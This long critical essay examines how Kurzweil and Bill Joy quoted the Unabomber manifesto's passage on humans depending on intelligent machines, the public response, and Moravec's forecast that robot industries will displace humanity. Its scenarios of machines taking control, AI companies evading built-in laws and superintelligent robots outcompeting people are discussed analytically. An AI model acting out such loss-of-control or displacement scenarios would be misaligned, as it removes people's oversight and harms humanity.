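The second reason doesn't fit the extract. Paragraphs 172 to 174 contain no attacks on machines and no calls for them. If Kurzweil had wanted an example of violent Ludditism, he could have used paragraph 166, where Kaczynski says that revolutionaries should destroy the factories and burn the technical books. Instead he chose three of the calmest paragraphs in the manifesto, which are about the subject of his own book. The first and third reasons explain that choice much better.

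After Joy's essay had made the passage famous, Kurzweil gave a further explanation in a panel discussion published as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). He said that critics had faulted his first book for not dwelling enough on the dangers of technology, so he decided to focus on them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that Joy then picked up on the "downside scenarios". This account is believable and fits the dialogue, where Kurzweil keeps letting Molly press him on the risks. It explains why he wanted somebody to state the dangers, but not why he picked Kaczynski.

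Kurzweil's memory for detail was also imprecise by then. He told the panel that Joy's article came out about eight months after their talk at Lake Tahoe, but it was about a year and a half. In 2002 he also had some reason to present the dangers as something he had deliberately put before the public, since it was Joy who had become known for warning about them.

### Whether quoting him rewards the bombing

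Molly remains uncomfortable and reminds Kurzweil that Kaczynski is a confessed murderer. He says he is glad that Kaczynski is in prison, then adds that "terrorism is effective, and that's why it survives." She disagrees because she thinks terrorism makes people regard the terrorist's ideas as crazy.

Kurzweil replies that people have more than one reaction. He borrows the phrase "society of mind", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's name for the idea that a mind consists of many smaller parts. One part, Kurzweil says, concludes that Kaczynski's acts were evil and crazy, so his thesis must be too. Another thinks that anyone who goes to such extremes must feel very strongly, and that perhaps a more moderate version of Kaczynski's views deserves a hearing.

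This is plausible as psychology, but neither reaction is a good way to judge an argument. The strength of a man's feelings about the industrial system is not evidence of whether people will drift into depending on machines. Michael A. Weinstein, a professor of political theory, started from a sounder rule. He writes that political theorists learn to distrust ideas that are current because they are backed by force, and that when the manifesto came out he "studiously ignored it." He read it carefully only after a student and then a colleague had pressed it on him.

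Kurzweil doesn't apply his remark about terrorism to his own book, though the book is an obvious case. Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that "we've had to kill people" to get the message before the public and make a lasting impression. Without the bombs, the *Post* would not have printed the text, and Kurzweil would very probably never have seen it. This history doesn't make the passage false or mean that Kurzweil was wrong to print it, but he could have told readers at the start who wrote it and how it came to be published.

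### Where he parts company with Kaczynski

Kurzweil quotes a second extract to show Molly what he agrees with. In it, Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a single system whose parts depend on one another, so nobody can keep the good parts and throw out the bad. His example is modern medicine, which needs chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and a rich society to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil gives no paragraph number, but the extract is the whole of paragraph 121. FC put it under a heading with the same claim about "good" and "bad" parts.

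Kurzweil comments "So far, so good" on the claim that the good and bad parts of technology always come together. His acceptance is odd, because this is one of Kaczynski's weaker claims. Medicine depends on chemistry, but not on everything that chemists make. Countries have taken the lead out of petrol and phased out the refrigerants that were damaging the ozone layer, and their hospitals kept running. The claim also undermines Kurzweil's own position. At the end of the dialogue he tells Molly that people can "shape technology" and channel its direction, which is hard to do if the good and bad parts can't be separated. Molly points out a related contradiction, since he told her earlier that the advance of technology is inexorable. He answers that it is, but that "we do have some choices." His only example is his own work, which he describes as an attempt to make good ones.

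Kurzweil says he disagrees with Kaczynski at the next step, the judgment that the bad parts of technology outweigh the good. He doesn't call this judgment crazy, and he grants that humanity may come to regret its technological path. But he says it is his "fundamental belief" that the gains are worth the risk, though he can't easily demonstrate this.

But Kaczynski goes in a different direction, opening paragraph 121 with the claim that industrial society "cannot be reformed in favor of freedom". In paragraph 122 he argues that even a good part of technology would do harm by itself. If doctors cured diabetes, he writes, people with a genetic tendency to it would survive and have children, the genes would spread, and society would have to resort to eugenics or genetic engineering. Governments would then regulate the genes of everyone's children. The biology is shaky, but his complaint is clearly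 about freedom. Kurzweil turns it into a weighing of harms against benefits, and the benefits he lists are wealth, health, longer lives and knowledge. That list would not change the mind of a reader who cared about freedom as much as Kaczynski did.

Kurzweil says the chance to expand our minds, which he calls "an essential spiritual quest," matters more to him than the material gains. Molly asks whether we are to risk the survival of the human race for this. "Yeah, basically," he says. She isn't surprised that the Luddites hesitate. He adds that the material gains are drawing society down this path, so most of the people sharing the risk have not chosen the quest. Kaczynski had complained in paragraph 180 that the technophiles were taking "us all" on a reckless ride, and Kurzweil does little to contradict him.

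### What he left out

Kurzweil printed three of the nine paragraphs in "The Future," 172 to 174. He left out paragraph 171, which sets up the question, and paragraphs 175 to 179, which end with the call to dump the whole system. The three he chose make sense by themselves and are about machines more capable than people, his subject throughout the book. Nothing in the chapter suggests that he was hiding the rest, but the omissions change the argument, mostly in his favor.

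Without paragraphs 171 and 179, the passage contains a warning but no recommendation. Kurzweil supplies the recommendation later, in his own words, and rejects it almost immediately. His readers therefore learn what Kaczynski wanted, but not how he got there from a discussion of intelligent machines. They also see only the futures in which computer scientists succeed. A reader who thought artificial intelligence impossible could dismiss the warning, although in paragraph 175 Kaczynski describes an equally gloomy future in which computer scientists fail.

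Paragraphs 175 and 176, like most of "The New Luddite Challenge," are about jobs. Kaczynski describes something very like Kurzweil's skill ladder, but he draws attention to the people who can't climb it, and he doubts that the new jobs will be worth having. Kurzweil's table of progress since 1870 would have looked less conclusive beside these two paragraphs. In his forecast for 2009, Kurzweil does mention an underclass that the skill ladder has left behind.

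The most important omission is paragraphs 177 and 178, where Kaczynski predicts that engineers will redesign the human race. The last lines of paragraph 174, which Kurzweil did print, mention engineered human beings, but only as contented captives whom others have altered. Kurzweil's proposed way out is for people to alter themselves to keep up. Kaczynski had already considered a future in which technology remakes human beings, and it was one of his reasons for wanting to bring down the system.

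## How Joy used the passage in Wired

Joy got the passage from Kurzweil in person. Both men had spoken at Telecosm in the autumn of 1998, and they met by chance in the hotel bar after their sessions. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. He had missed Kurzweil's talk and the panel after it, so he heard Kurzweil and Searle continue the argument they had begun there. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

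Joy had heard such talk before and had always considered sentient robots science fiction. He took it seriously this time largely because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Searle's objection, even if correct, would not have removed the danger described in the passage Joy was about to read, because Kaczynski's machines only have to make good decisions, and he doesn't say whether they are conscious.

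Kurzweil gave Joy the partial preprint in the bar. Joy writes that it made him more uneasy, that he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the dangers, and that one passage troubled him most.

Joy then took about a year and a half to publish, not the eight months that Kurzweil remembered in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*. Markoff (2000) reported that the April issue of *Wired* went on sale in mid-March 2000. Joy could not have finished much sooner, because he cites a December 1999 article in *Nature*.

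Kurzweil's version slightly overstates his own influence. In the summer of 1999, during the months Kurzweil forgot, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy had come to think that nanotechnology, the subject of much of his essay, might never work, and he writes that this news "radically changed" his opinion.

### The heading and the delayed name

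Joy quotes all three paragraphs, about 600 words, by far the longest quotation in the essay. He introduces them only as a passage about a dystopian scenario and prints the heading "THE NEW LUDDITE CHALLENGE" above them. The heading is Kurzweil's, and in his book it covers several pages, mostly about weavers, jobs and schooling. In *Wired*, it appears above Kaczynski's words alone and looks like part of the quotation.

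Some readers attributed the words to the wrong person. Kilty thought "New Luddite" was Joy's name for his own concerns, although Joy says in the essay that he is not a Luddite. The blog Afflictor later introduced the passage as the writing by Kurzweil that had spurred Joy on.

Joy, like Kurzweil, names Kaczynski only after the passage ends, and then tells his readers that in the book they would have had to turn the page to learn who wrote it. Kurzweil may not have planned the surprise, but Joy certainly did, because he had tried it on his friends. He would hand them the book, let them read the quotation, and "watch their reaction" when they discovered who had written it. Readers of *Wired* got the same surprise unless they looked up the note marked after "domestic animals" before reading on.

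Naming the author only after the passage is a fair way to make readers consider the argument before they think about who made it. But a reader's agreement with 600 words of smooth prose is weak evidence that the argument is sound, and the shock of the name may distract the reader from checking the premises.

Joy addresses the killings immediately, whereas Kurzweil left them to the dialogue at the end of his chapter. Joy says that he is no apologist for Kaczynski, mentions his friend Gelernter, whom Kaczynski injured, and calls Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane". He also calls Kaczynski a Luddite, but adds that saying so doesn't dismiss the argument. He finds it difficult to admit, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

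Joy's concession is narrower than Kurzweil's, since Kurzweil had been surprised by how much of the whole manifesto he agreed with. Joy's is also vague, because the passage contains both the dependence argument and the elite-control argument, and he never says which of them has merit or which premises he accepts.

### Note 1 and Joy's other sources

Joy's first endnote credits both Kurzweil and the manifesto, but it gives no page in Kurzweil's book and no paragraph number for the manifesto, though Kaczynski numbered every paragraph. The rest of the note is about the newspapers' decision to publish. Joy says he agrees with Gelernter and quotes him from *Drawing Life* (1997), giving the page number. Gelernter could see reasons for printing the manifesto, but wrote that he would have told the newspapers not to.

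Joy endorsed that opinion in a note to a long extract from the same manifesto, which is odd but not strictly inconsistent. The newspapers had to decide whether to give in to a man who was threatening to kill people, whereas by 2000 Kaczynski was in prison and anyone could read the text on the web.

Joy worked much more closely with some of his other sources than with others. He quotes the historian George Dyson from Dyson's own book, *Darwin Among the Machines*. He takes his warning about runaway nanotechnology from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. He had reread that book after more than ten years and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He gives page numbers for the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent.

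Joy's sourcing is less direct in his history of the atomic bomb. He relies on Richard Rhodes's *Visions of Technology* for part of his account of the 1946 plans to put atomic energy under international control, including Rhodes's opinion of why they failed. He twice quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the bomb, without giving a source. He takes a remark by the physicist Luis Alvarez about missile defense from an article by Arthur C. Clarke, who heard it from Alvarez.

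Joy also took a remark by the computer designer Danny Hillis from Kurzweil's book. Hillis had said that he was fond of his body but would accept a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Hillis was a friend, so Joy flew to Los Angeles, had dinner with him and his wife, and went through the ideas and passages he found disturbing. Hillis replied that humans and robots would merge gradually and that people would get used to it.

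Joy was not reassured, and Kaczynski wouldn't have been either. In paragraph 173 of the manifesto, humans lose control because the change is gradual and they get used to it.

Joy could mislead his readers even when he had read the original. He cites an op-ed by the journalist Gregg Easterbrook about genetically engineered rice, under a *New York Times* headline that ended "Unless the Luddites win." He asks whether his friend Amory Lovins and Lovins's coauthor Hunter Lovins, who had written about the dangers of such crops, are Luddites. Easterbrook objected in Wired's letters pages, *Rants & Raves* (2000), that the *Times* had put the word in the headline and that he had never used it in the article. Joy had quoted the headline correctly and identified it as a headline, but many readers assume that a writer chose the words printed above his text. Kilty made the same mistake about "New Luddite".

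### What Joy left out

Joy's extract begins and ends where Kurzweil's does, so readers of *Wired* also missed Kaczynski's call to dump the whole system. Joy left out everything Kurzweil wrote in response, including his statistics on jobs, his verdict that Kaczynski's vision is "neither compelling nor feasible", and the dialogue with Molly.

Without this material, readers can't tell why a hopeful book included the passage. Joy's complaint that Kurzweil understated the dangers also looks stronger than it should, because Joy's readers never learn that Kurzweil had agreed that people already depend on their machines. Joy does report Kurzweil's estimate that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through". He also discusses Kurzweil's proposal that people merge with machines, and doubts that the result would still be human, but he doesn't present the proposal as an answer to Kaczynski.

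The omission that most damages Joy's own case is Kurzweil's second extract, paragraph 121, where Kaczynski denies that anyone can discard the bad parts of technology and keep the good. Joy goes on to propose doing that. If Kaczynski was right, Joy's proposal would either fail or expand to cover much of medicine. There are good answers to Kaczynski's claim, but Joy doesn't give any.

Joy also leaves the term "power process" unexplained, although it appears near the end of the passage. He comes close to a similar idea late in the essay, where he quotes a Greek definition of happiness from Edith Hamilton's *The Greek Way* as the exercise of "vital powers" in a life that gives them scope. He concludes that people need meaningful challenges, and Kaczynski had said much the same about goals and effort. Joy hopes that people will find new outlets for their creative forces, but Kaczynski would probably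 have dismissed most of those outlets as surrogate activities.

### From dependence to relinquishment

Joy first comments that the passage describes unintended consequences. He connects it with Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will, and gives two examples. Doctors overused antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria, and attempts to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with DDT produced mosquitoes that DDT couldn't kill. He explains that the effects of changing such systems are hard to predict because the systems have many interacting parts.

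This is a poor description of the passage. In the dependence argument, people hand over more decisions to the machines because the machines decide well. The antibiotics example comes closer, since most of the prescriptions may have seemed sensible to the doctors who wrote them. But in the elite-control argument, the elite intends the worst consequences.

After quoting Moravec and describing the dinner with Hillis, Joy recalls Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a disease he has engineered. Joy adds in parentheses, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Kaczynski now matters to the argument as the kind of person to fear, and Joy drops his reasoning about machines. Joy doesn't mention him again outside the notes.

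Joy then reaches his main point, self-replication. A bomb explodes once, he writes, but a robot that can copy itself may become many and get out of control. Engineered organisms and microscopic machines could multiply the same way. He calls the three fields GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but he expects knowledge alone to be enough to misuse GNR, and he fears "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

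Joy is afraid of what the average man might do with a personal computer, which is nearly the reverse of Kaczynski's fear of the elite that runs the large systems.

Joy's remedy is relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejects colonizing space as an alternative because people might take their problems with them. He also rejects building shields against each technology because he thinks the side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies. He proposes inspections on an unprecedented scale, an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath for scientists and engineers, and whistleblowing where necessary. He admits that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action.

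Joy's main precedent is the American decision to give up biological weapons, which came before an international ban in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years. Inspectors would find it even harder to monitor technologies that companies and universities use every day.

### Whether the conclusion needs the passage

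Joy's case for relinquishment comes down to this:

1. GNR technologies can copy themselves, so one attack or accident could spread across the world.
2. Almost anyone with the right knowledge and a computer will be able to use them.
3. No defense will be good enough in time.
4. People should therefore stop pursuing some of this knowledge.

Joy could have cut the passage without changing any of these steps, and he generally left it out when he argued the case elsewhere. In *Killjoy* (2000), an April interview with Salon, he lists seven differences between the new technologies and nuclear ones, including their speed of development, self-replication, cheap access and the impossibility of recalling them once released. He mentions neither Kaczynski nor dependence. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summarized Joy's thesis for a local newspaper before a lecture in Princeton. The summary credits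 Kurzweil with inspiring the thesis and covers its essential points without mentioning Kaczynski.

A distinction Joy made that same year shows how far he had moved from the passage. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he told Walker that people can each behave reasonably and still produce an unacceptable result together, as when they damage the environment. He called this an indirect threat. He said the new technologies pose a direct threat from individual behavior, which he thought more dire. The passage's dependence argument describes an indirect threat, because each person delegates sensibly and together they lose control.

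Relinquishment wouldn't do much about dependence either. A machine that runs a hospital better than people can doesn't need to copy itself or spread a disease, so Joy's limits would probably not apply to it. He was trying to make such machines more trustworthy, and told Salon that he wanted more reliable systems for hospitals, air traffic control and public safety. He saw no conflict with his warning, because an attacker needs overwhelming force and has little use for reliability. That answers the worry about attackers, but people will be more willing to depend on a more reliable machine and will find it harder to switch off.

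Joy could have used the passage to answer the objection that people should wait until a technology causes trouble before giving it up. Kaczynski's answer would be that by then people won't be able to live without it. Joy answers only that people can copy ideas freely, so no one can take an idea back once it is out. Both answers are plausible, and they support each other.

The passage suits the essay's title. Machines that did everything better would make people superfluous, and in that sense the future wouldn't need them. The title fits an engineered plague less well, because a plague might kill everyone without making people unnecessary. Joy also had an honest reason to include the passage, because he was describing how he became frightened, and the passage was what had frightened him.

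### How readers took the quotation

Joy's readers noticed the Unabomber immediately. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, also published in March 2000, complained that "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals" had pounced on the extract, although Joy's thesis was about the risks of future technology. The article was right about the thesis, but Joy was partly responsible for the attention the extract got, because he had put it near the beginning, quoted it at great length, and withheld its author's name for effect.

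Virginia Postrel was far more hostile. In *Joy, to the World*, published in Reason, she wrote that Joy had "snagged" the scenario from the Unabomber manifesto, but she did not mention that he had found it in Kurzweil's book. In her summary, we come to depend on wonderful robots and "essentially bore ourselves to death". The passage does describe a purposeless life, but the deaths in it are caused by the elite, not by boredom.

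According to *Responses to Joy in Wired*, an online post from June 2000, *Wired* printed letters from 85 readers. The post's writer had hoped the readers would "rake Joy over the coals", but was disappointed that many shared the forebodings of Joy and the Unabomber.

Amy Larkin, an executive producer, was one of the few who quoted Kaczynski. She chose the sentence about the human race never being "foolish enough to hand over all the power to the machines", and answered that people had already surrendered their air, land and water to the automobile. Larkin seems to have thought she was disagreeing with Kaczynski, but he mentions the opinion in that sentence only to reject it. He had also used cars as an example himself in paragraph 127, which neither Kurzweil nor Joy reprinted.

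David Morton, a historian of engineering at Rutgers University, made a better criticism when he wrote that Joy quotes people who fear what an elite might do with technology but is "apparently blind" to his own place in that elite. Relinquishment makes this problem worse, because someone has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous and then inspect everyone else. Peter Trei, a software engineer, expected people who wanted tighter control over others to cite the essay. Joy acknowledges the loss of privacy but never asks whether his inspectors might become the elite that Kaczynski described.

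In an interview with *The Washington Post*, according to Postrel, Joy himself compared his warning to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The television host Charles Gibson then told viewers that the article's contents "are being compared" to the letter. By July, Wired was quoting a similar sentence from *The Times* of London as a sign of the essay's importance, without indicating that Joy had made the comparison himself.

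### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil wrote a short letter for the same issue and a full reply that October. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agrees with Joy that the dangers are real and says he often defends Joy on panels when other speakers call the technologies impossible. But he objects to Joy's remedy, and sees their disagreement as one of "granularity", meaning how large a piece of technology people should give up at a time.

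He begins with Kaczynski, who, he says, would have people renounce all technology. This repeats the exaggeration in his book. He then turns to giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, which he calls only slightly less sweeping and attributes to Joy. He has several objections:

- Nanotechnology is the result of a general trend toward smaller devices, which thousands of separate projects are pursuing, so there is no single program to stop.
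- Banning whole fields would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases.
- A country that gave up such technologies would ruin its economy.
- The work would continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise.

These are serious objections to a ban on nanotechnology, but Joy hadn't clearly asked for one. He never specified what knowledge people should give up, and he thought engineered rice was probably a good thing if its developers took care. He told Salon that either people's actions, the information or the tools would have to be restricted. He suggested secret patents, then immediately doubted they would work. Kurzweil was answering a broader proposal than Joy had made, though Joy had been vague enough to invite that reading.

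Kurzweil prefers "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Another is the engineer Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which machines would have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server. If the machines began to spread, the server's operators could withhold the instructions. That would help against accidents, but a terrorist could build a machine that didn't need the server. Kurzweil accepts that such rules are not enough, and wants them to give people time to build defenses.

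He cites computer viruses as evidence that defenses can keep up. He estimates that the harm they do is much less than a tenth of one percent of the good that computers do, and he expects people to respond far more vigorously to something lethal. Joy had given Walker the opposite view, arguing that a defender has to stop every virus while an attacker needs only one to get through. Joy's argument is stronger, because programmers learned to stop computer viruses by suffering many attacks and repairing the damage, and no one can repair the damage from a lethal epidemic in that way.

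Kurzweil also quotes Kaczynski against Joy. He attributes the words to "one observer", prints paragraph 121, and only then names Kaczynski, as Joy had famously done. He replaces the words "in favor of freedom" with an ellipsis, so readers can't see what kind of reform Kaczynski thought was impossible. As in his book, Kurzweil accepts Kaczynski's claim that the good parts of technology can't be separated from the bad. That claim is now more awkward for him, because his fine-grained rules require engineers to separate good uses from bad within a single field.

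In November, in a talk later published as *The 21st Century* (2001), Kurzweil called Joy's prescription "basically totalitarian". Postrel had already called it totalitarian, and pointed out that inspectors would have to watch every garage and basement on a planet of six billion people. The objection is stronger coming from her than from Kurzweil, because his October article includes "computer-assisted surveillance" among the protections people will need. Both he and Joy would give some people a great deal of power over everyone else, though Joy's inspectors would probably have more.

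Five years later, the two men agreed about the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 million people. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had put its full genome on the web. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in *The New York Times* in October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected to the genome's release. An excerpt from the Foresight Institute shows that they asked for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against viruses. The article combined the limits on knowledge that Joy had asked for in *Wired* with the defenses that Kurzweil had proposed in reply.

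## Moravec's claim that robots will replace humans

Joy's second long quotation comes from Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Joy writes that he found the book around the time he was trying out the Kaczynski passage on his friends, and that it gave him more material to show them.

Joy can't have got this quotation from Kurzweil. In the first note to his sixth chapter, Kurzweil describes *Robot* as "not yet available as of this writing", so anything he took from Moravec had to come from earlier work, such as *Mind Children*. Kurzweil and Moravec were finishing their books at about the same time. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) is dated May 1998, a few months before Joy met Kurzweil at Lake Tahoe.

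*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) is an earlier version of chapter 5 of the book, the chapter that Joy quotes, and has the same title and section headings. Kurzweil could have read this version, but it doesn't contain the paragraphs that Joy quotes.

Kurzweil and Moravec are also easy to mix up because they agreed about so much. In a panel discussion transcribed in organism.earth's *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec said that he agreed with most of what Kurzweil had said but favored a different route to machine intelligence. Joy made a mix-up more likely by giving no page number for the Moravec extract. The only endnote nearby explains the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

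### How robots could price people out of existence

The extract is just under 200 words, about a third the length of the Kaczynski passage. Moravec begins by claiming that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. His example is South America, whose marsupials (mammals that typically carry their young in pouches) lived apart from the placental mammals of the north until the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. The northern animals had only slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems, but according to Moravec they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

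He then applies this to a completely free market, where robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would bid the prices up beyond anything people could pay. People who couldn't buy the necessities of life would die out as a side effect of this competition, without the robots ever attacking them.

In an invented example, a town of 100 people has one power station, which produces 1,000 units of energy a day. Each person earns $10 a day and needs two units to grow food and keep warm. At $1 a unit, staying alive costs $2 a day. Then two robot companies move in, each able to make $3 worth of goods from a unit. They bid against each other until the price is close to $3, and staying alive costs about $6 a day. When better robots can make $8 worth of goods from a unit, the price rises to about $8. Staying alive then costs about $16 a day, but the people still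 earn only $10, even though they are as productive as before.

In his third paragraph, Moravec says the government can tax the robots' output and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. In the example, the power station now takes in $8,000 a day. A 20 percent tax would raise $1,600, or $16 for each person, which is exactly what they need.

In these paragraphs, Moravec also leaves out who gets paid for the matter and energy. If the townspeople in the example owned the power station, the $8,000 would go to them, each would get $80 a day, and the robots would have made them rich. High prices for matter and energy ruin only the people who have none to sell. So the argument also assumes that most people own very little or will lose what they own. That may well be true, but it is a claim about property, and the comparison with marsupials doesn't support it because marsupials never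 owned South America.

Moravec himself points out in the 1993 version that owners, unlike workers, keep their income when machines take over. He mentions a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. The economic danger in that version is also almost the reverse of the one Joy quotes. Robots fill warehouses with very cheap goods, but people could starve because wages have disappeared and nobody has the money to buy them. In the passage Joy quotes, people could starve because the cost of living rises.

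The biological evidence is weaker than Moravec suggests. South America still has around a hundred kinds of opossum, and one opossum species has spread as far north as Canada. Some of the large pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived, and many of the southern animals that looked like deer weren't marsupials. Moravec could drop the example without weakening his argument much, because humans have wiped out plenty of species, as he says in the next paragraph.

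### The heading above the extract

Joy printed Moravec's section heading, "The Short Run (Early 2000s)", above the quotation. A *Wired* reader in the spring of 2000 could easily have thought that a leading roboticist expected robots to squeeze humans out of existence within a few years.

In the preface, Moravec forecast four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, with the spatial sense of a lizard, then the adaptability of a mouse, the imagination of a monkey and finally human reasoning. He thought thousand-dollar computers would match people in about forty years, and admitted that his schedule was probably too bold in the short run. He did not expect robots to replace humans in the early 2000s. The heading marks the first of three periods in the chapter. In the 1993 version, automation starts to take large numbers of jobs in the early 2000s, and the next two periods are "around 2050"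 and "2100 and beyond".

As with "The New Luddite Challenge" earlier in the essay, Joy copied a heading along with a quotation, and the heading caused confusion. He took this one directly from Moravec's own book, so quoting from the original did not prevent the problem.

### What Moravec wanted to do about it

Moravec spends much of the chapter on how people could live well once they have no work. Case describes the picture of employment in *Robot* as a triangle, with badly paid jobs at the wide base and elite jobs at the tip. Robots enter at the bottom and push people upward, eventually forcing everyone out through the top. Moravec's solution is a pension, and he told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that governments could tax automated companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

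Moravec's models for this life include the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do elsewhere, and Switzerland. He also thought that people had evolved for leisure, since a hunter-gatherer in a good location could get several days' food in an afternoon.

The pension depends on the robots' continuing to pay it. According to Joy, Moravec thinks that people's chief task in the coming century is "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries", and that the way to do it is to decree by law that they be "nice". This sounds feeble, and Joy probably meant it to. In the 1993 version Moravec has a good deal more than a decree in mind:

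- Only humans would vote, so they would write the tax laws.
- Engineers would build a version of corporate law into the software that decides what each company wants, so that the company had no desire to cheat.
- Other companies would have to act together against any company that broke the law.
- Companies that grew too large would have to split up.

Moravec concedes that the companies might interpret their laws creatively, and that the laws would then need a period of tuning. This is a large concession, because the companies would be far more intelligent than the people tuning them. Taxes are also a weak point, because he expects companies to leave places that tax them too heavily. In a 1995 interview, excerpted by Elon University, he agreed that the system was unstable and said that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

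Joy also quotes Moravec on how a human could be seriously dangerous "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". Moravec had made nearly the same remark in 1993, explaining that a human, unlike a company, has no built-in laws. His answer was that anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave Earth for good. Joy leaves out this answer, so his readers might suppose that Moravec had none.

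But the answer only moves the danger into space. In *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, Fehlinger (2001) copied the relevant pages of *Robot* into an online discussion, and they match the 1993 version almost word for word. Moravec calls the emigrants "Exes", a group that includes former companies and former humans. They compete freely, and one that falls behind its neighbors is likely to become raw material for them. He adds that this may be the routine fate of humans who wait too long to leave Earth. A few pages later he writes that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" and that something in space will eventually return to do harm.

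Joy is therefore right that Moravec expects robots to replace humans. The taxes and built-in laws would only delay this, perhaps for a long time, and Moravec doesn't claim otherwise.

### Robots as children

In his web preview of the book, Moravec writes that robots could fairly quickly "displace us from existence". He says this alarms him less than it does many people because he considers the robots our "mind children". He thinks we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute."

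The phrase comes from the title of his 1988 book, and he explained the idea behind it several times. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from that book, begins with the information that evolution stores in DNA and then describes learning as a faster kind of evolution. Moravec (1991) takes the argument further in *The Universal Robot*. People inherit DNA from their parents, but also a culture, through language, example, books and lately machines. He thinks the culture already contains far more information than the DNA and is the larger part of us. Until now it has needed human bodies to carry it, but intelligent robots would let it continue without them. He writes that our biological heritage would not be lost either, since libraries at least would store it.

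Moravec also complains that too much of what people have worked to learn dies with them, whereas a machine could keep it. The passage, from *Mind Children*, is collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec*. He compares the machines of the 1980s to newborns that still need their parents' constant attention. He promises that what awaits us is "not oblivion", a line Rasmus quotes alongside a review of the book.

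Whether it would be good for robots to replace humans depends on what a person values. If what matters about humanity is its accumulated knowledge and art, and robots carry all of that forward, then little is lost. But most people also care whether humans continue to exist. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but they don't usually expect their children to outbid them for food. Parents also die whether or not they have children, whereas humanity could continue for many more generations without the robots.

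It is also doubtful that the robots who inherit the future would take after us. In 1991 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines were sharing our goals and being shaped by our values. But in the preview he says the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences, those beyond human constraints, and competition would decide which of them survived. In the 1993 version he replies that a good reputation is very valuable to someone who lives forever, so most Exes would stay decent. But this gives them much less reason to be decent to slow, poor creatures with nothing to trade than to one another, and Moravec himself expects those creatures to do badly.

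Joy disagrees with Moravec's comparison of robots to children, but doesn't tell his readers that Moravec made it. Later in the essay, while discussing Kurzweil's idea that people might download their minds into machines, Joy writes that "the robots would in no sense be our children", but he never mentions Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

Joy calls the extract "A textbook dystopia". That is a fair description of the second paragraph, in which people starve because they can't pay. But in the third paragraph the same people live in style on the robots' labor, and later in the chapter they have health, leisure and nearly anything they want to buy. Kirkus Reviews called this period a "science-fictional utopia" and noted that Moravec was content for the machines to replace us entirely afterward. A dystopia is normally a bad society to live in, and Moravec is describing a very comfortable one that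 comes to an end. Joy turned this hopeful prediction into a warning by quoting two alarming paragraphs and one mildly reassuring one. Readers may reasonably think humanity's replacement would be terrible, but Joy should have told them that Moravec was looking forward to it.

### Whether Moravec supports Kaczynski

Joy calls the material in *Robot* "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". He doesn't say which of Kaczynski's arguments he means, and whether the material supports Kaczynski depends on which one it is.

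Moravec most strongly supports the passage's starting assumption, that computer scientists will build machines that do everything better than people. Kaczynski only asks his readers to suppose this. Moravec, who had spent his career building robots, expected it to happen and gave dates. If he was right, nobody could dismiss the passage as idle supposition. The two men also agree that people would lose their economic value, and that things could go badly without anybody intending it. The last point fits Kaczynski's argument about dependence on machines, but not his scenario in which elites set out to get rid of everyone else.

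The extract doesn't support Kaczynski's dependence argument, in which people hand decisions to machines that look after them so well that they can't do without the machines, and so can't switch them off. It doesn't support this because the machines in Moravec's free market don't look after people. Someone who can't afford electricity in that market doesn't depend on a robot company in Kaczynski's sense, and might survive if the company were shut down.

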